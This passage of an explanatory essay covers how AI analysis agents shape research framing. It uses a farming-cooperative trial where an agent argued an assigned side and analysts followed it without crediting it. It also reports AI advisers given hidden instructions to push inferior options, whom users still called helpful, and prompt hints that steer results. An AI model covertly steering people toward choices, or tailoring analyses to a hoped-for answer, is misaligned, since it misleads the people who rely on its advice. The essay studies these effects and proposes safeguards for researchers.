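- compare farms' levels of productivity with adjustments, or compare how productivity changed over time
- cover only the enrolled farms, or the full membership
- count every farm equally, or weight farms by production

Both options were defensible each time. A coin flip decided which one the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent had to make an honest case and could change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

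An invented example shows what depends on these choices. Suppose the service raises yields by 5% on the 40% of farms that have enrolled, and would raise them by 1% on the rest. It also raises each farm's operating costs by 4%. If every farm counts equally, the gain in productivity is:

| Measure | Enrolled farms | All member farms |
|---|---|---|
| Crop yield per hectare | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| Yield relative to operating costs | 1.0% | −1.3% |

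Only the top-left figure meets the board's target. An analyst who accepts an agent's preference for yield per hectare and enrolled farms will therefore recommend extending the service, but one who uses any other combination will recommend against it.

Across the four decisions, analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. Zhang and Coston note that the figure was 92% for the outcome measure alone. Some of this agreement was chance, because a coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, and analysts who ignored the agent would still have matched it half the time. A better measure of the agent's influence is that analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. If nobody deliberately did the opposite of what the agent suggested, its side determined 72% of the choices. Analysts would have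 made the other 28% the same way regardless, and half of those (14%) matched the agent by chance, which brings the total to 86%.

Already having an opinion gave analysts limited protection against the agent's influence. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that analysts who had taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. They switched about 7% of the time when it agreed, a figure inferred from the trial's estimated difference of 53 percentage points. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

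The analysts' accounts would have misled a reader about the agent's role. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The agent was also randomly assigned a position on the final recommendation, which changed the result by an estimated 17 points, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the agent's positions on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 72-point effect, but its result is what one would expect if the choice of measure and farms largely determines the recommendation.

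The trial probably overstates the influence of an ordinary agent, because the researchers instructed this one to argue for one side. The trial also used a single task with synthetic data. The analysts were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. IT之家 reports that experience and education didn't reliably reduce the agent's influence, but a comparison within a group of 50 would detect only a large difference. The researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 people had started, which matters little for an effect as large as 72 points.

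Even an agent with no assigned side favors certain options. KIberblick reports that such an agent chose the same five in 91% of runs. If many research teams accepted this agent's suggestions, they would tend to make the same choices, and readers could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

### Would researchers reject a poor framing?

In the trial, analysts' choices depended heavily on which option the agent supported, although the merits of the options were the same for everyone. Both options were defensible, so the trial can't show how readily analysts would accept a bad one. But if researchers respond in the same way to poor framings, they will adopt them about as readily as good ones.

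An experiment on everyday decisions gives some reason to worry about relying on AI this way. Sabour, Liu and colleagues asked 233 people to rate options such as fitness trackers before and after consulting an AI adviser. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that when advisers had hidden instructions to promote an inferior option, the odds of people preferring an inferior option rose roughly five- to eightfold. In the financial decisions, 87% and 79% of participants still called the two misleading advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. However, expert analysts might be harder to mislead about statistics than shoppers are about fitness trackers, and most poor framings are honest mistakes rather than manipulation.

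In a smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals took a data-science hiring test with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Those with more expertise more often divided up the task and checked the agent's work, but finished less of it. The study doesn't show that delegation caused the invalid solutions, because participants chose how much to delegate, and those who found the test hardest may have delegated most.

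In the farming task, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, according to IT之家. The median time was also shorter with AI, at 65 minutes instead of 90. A researcher who gave up the agent to keep control of the framing would therefore probably make more errors in the analysis. But a reviewer who looks only for errors will miss the agent's influence on the framing, since choosing to measure yield per hectare isn't an error.

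### When AI analysts disagree

The agent's framing would be easier to trust if independent runs reached the same conclusion. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tested this by giving AI analysts the same data, hypothesis and estimand. The study used four language models from 2025 and three datasets, which concerned whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether watching more TV news goes with a closer link between people's ideology and their policy views.

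In the March 2026 version of the study, 3,303 of 4,946 runs (67%) passed an AI auditor's check for problems such as invented results and the wrong estimand. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites a pass rate of 86% for the same study, so the pass rate apparently differs between versions.

Even the runs that passed gave different answers. On the TV-news question, some found a positive effect and others a negative one. They differed in how many variables they controlled for, which regression method they used and how they combined survey years. The researchers had fixed the estimand, so none of this variation came from choosing different targets. An agent that also chose the target could produce an even wider range of answers.

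People disagree in the same way. When 29 teams analysed the red-card data in an earlier study, 20 found significant evidence of bias and 9 didn't. AI makes it much easier to produce many analyses and report only the most convenient one.

Bertran and colleagues also varied the prompt, from describing the hypothesis as implausible to openly encouraging the AI analyst to search for a supporting result. Between these two extremes, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 percentage points on the TV-news question and 66 on the programming question. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs told to look for support, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

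Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, but *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found that agents tended to choose final analyses that matched the beliefs assigned to them. Even a mild hint in the prompt about what the researcher hopes to find may therefore influence the analysis.

A detailed formulation can reduce the disagreement. When Bertran and colleagues supplied the documented method of one human red-card team, the AI estimates clustered around that team's result. This helps check whether a method is clear enough for others to repeat, but every run could still share a mistake in the method.

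### The case for letting AI help choose the question

The optimistic case naturally starts with AI's successes in mathematics. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, although people had already posed the conjecture.

Economics provides more direct evidence about formulation. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, built a system that works from the data and code published with economics articles. For 923 articles, it developed an extension that wasn't in the original but fitted its goals and assumptions. Economists had still supplied those goals and assumptions, along with the data, and the count doesn't show how many of the extensions other economists would find useful.

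Language models may also be able to help choose among questions. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-written research ideas on qualities such as novelty and importance. GPT-6 Astra's scores agreed with the experts' scores (correlation 0.59) about as well as the experts' scores agreed with one another (average correlation 0.57). The exception was soundness, which was also the quality the experts agreed on least. Soundness is probably the most important of these qualities for formulation.

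Agreement about how promising an idea looks doesn't show whether it will work. *rTaste* compared the outcomes of small experiments with the expectations of the agents that had proposed them, and found weaknesses in how the agents judged their own proposals. It also found that, on average, a team of agents didn't propose measurably better experiments than a single agent using the same model.

A different argument is that people don't need AI to frame questions reliably, because they can check the framing themselves. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026), an essay on Stanford's computer science website, makes this case for mathematics. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is long, and few people can follow it, but the theorem itself is short: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If somebody writes the theorem and its proof in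 Lean, software checks every step, and a person only has to check that the formal statement means what it should.

This saves work, and it saves more as AI-written proofs become longer and harder to follow. But even a short statement takes some care to check. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a version of Fermat's theorem about all natural numbers would be false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A more dangerous mistake would be to require n to be greater than 2 and less than 3. No whole number meets both conditions, so the statement would be vacuously true, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Miranda acknowledges that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof.

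### When the statement is the hard part to check

The argument works less well outside mathematics, because a short statement can still be hard to check. In the ambulance problem, anyone who knows some algebra can confirm where the average wait is shortest, but they can't tell from the algebra whether the average is what the town cares about.

The same difficulty arises when a formulation depends on facts outside it. The child-welfare target takes one line to write, but whether it can be recovered from the data depends on what staff heard on the phone and never recorded. The simulated drive train fitted all its measurements, and only a separate check showed that its motor created energy.

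Checking a formulation means comparing the formal statement with the researcher's description of the problem, and then comparing that description with what the researcher needs to find out. The second comparison is usually easy for a well-known mathematical conjecture, because mathematicians already agree on what it means and why it matters, but for a problem in a hospital or a farming cooperative it may take most of the effort.

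Miranda accepts that deciding what to ask may remain a human task, and argues that automatic proof-checking frees people to concentrate on it. The trial with the farming cooperative suggests that they won't necessarily do so. The agent wrote the code, which freed the analysts to think about what to measure, but they mostly accepted the agent's choice.

### A procedure for researchers

Asking for alternatives has the most direct evidence. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif et al., 2026) asked 48 novice analysts to estimate an effect before and after seeing AI-generated analyses. Each analyst saw one extreme result for one question and three or nine results for another.

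The researchers measured how much weight people gave to an extreme result:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (extreme result − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 0, sees a result of 10 and settles on 6 gives that result a weight of 0.6. Seeing several analyses reduced the weight by about 0.28 and moved people's final estimates closer to the middle of the range. It also added a little over two minutes and made the task feel harder. Showing nine analyses had no clear advantage over showing three. When asked what they would try next, participants rarely suggested a specific alternative of their own.

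The middle of the range isn't necessarily correct. Human experts designed the alternatives in this experiment, but a language model's alternatives might all share a mistake. In the child-welfare problem, for example, it could offer three different regressions that all make the mistake of predicting the recorded outcome.

Zhang and Coston propose guidelines for writing prompts and reviewing AI-written analyses, but say that further research must establish whether the guidelines help. The steps below also need testing, and each is marked with how much evidence supports it.

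1. **Write down the purpose before consulting the AI (judgement).** For the cooperative, this could be "The board will offer the service to every farm or end it, and wants to know whether the benefits justify the costs." That is a reason to cover all member farms and to include operating costs. A written purpose gives the researcher something to test the agent's arguments against. But many analysts in the trial abandoned a position they had already taken, so writing it down may not be enough.
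2. **Ask for about three rival formulations and the assumptions behind each (evidence for showing rivals, judgement for the rest).** At least one rival should have a different target, not just a different method. Turner suggests giving the agent standing instructions to state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.
3. **Compare the code with the explanation (evidence that the two often differ).** In Zhang and Coston's study, models often described decision dependency correctly and then wrote code that ignored it. For the cooperative, the researcher should check which column the code uses as the outcome and which farms it includes. No trial has yet shown how many errors researchers would catch this way.
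4. **Change one assumption at a time and see whether the conclusion moves (evidence that it often does).** In the farming example, changing either the measure or the farms covered reverses the recommendation. The researcher should choose the changes before seeing any results and report all of them, or this step becomes a search for a convenient answer. A conclusion that doesn't move is only weak reassurance, because every version may share the same error.
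5. **Have someone else choose the formulation (judgement).** This person should see the purpose and the rivals but not the agent's recommendation, and shouldn't ask the same model for advice. For the cooperative, a board member may be a better choice than another statistician, because the decision depends on what the board values. The experts in *InsightPro* agreed only moderately about research ideas, so a second person's choice isn't automatically right, but a disagreement shows that the choice needs a defence.

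Researchers could test the whole procedure by repeating the farming trial and asking a random half of the analysts to follow it. If the procedure makes their choices independent of the coin flip, these analysts should side with the agent about 50% of the time instead of 86%. Researchers should also count serious errors in both groups, since greater independence would not be worthwhile if it brought back the mistakes that the agent had prevented.
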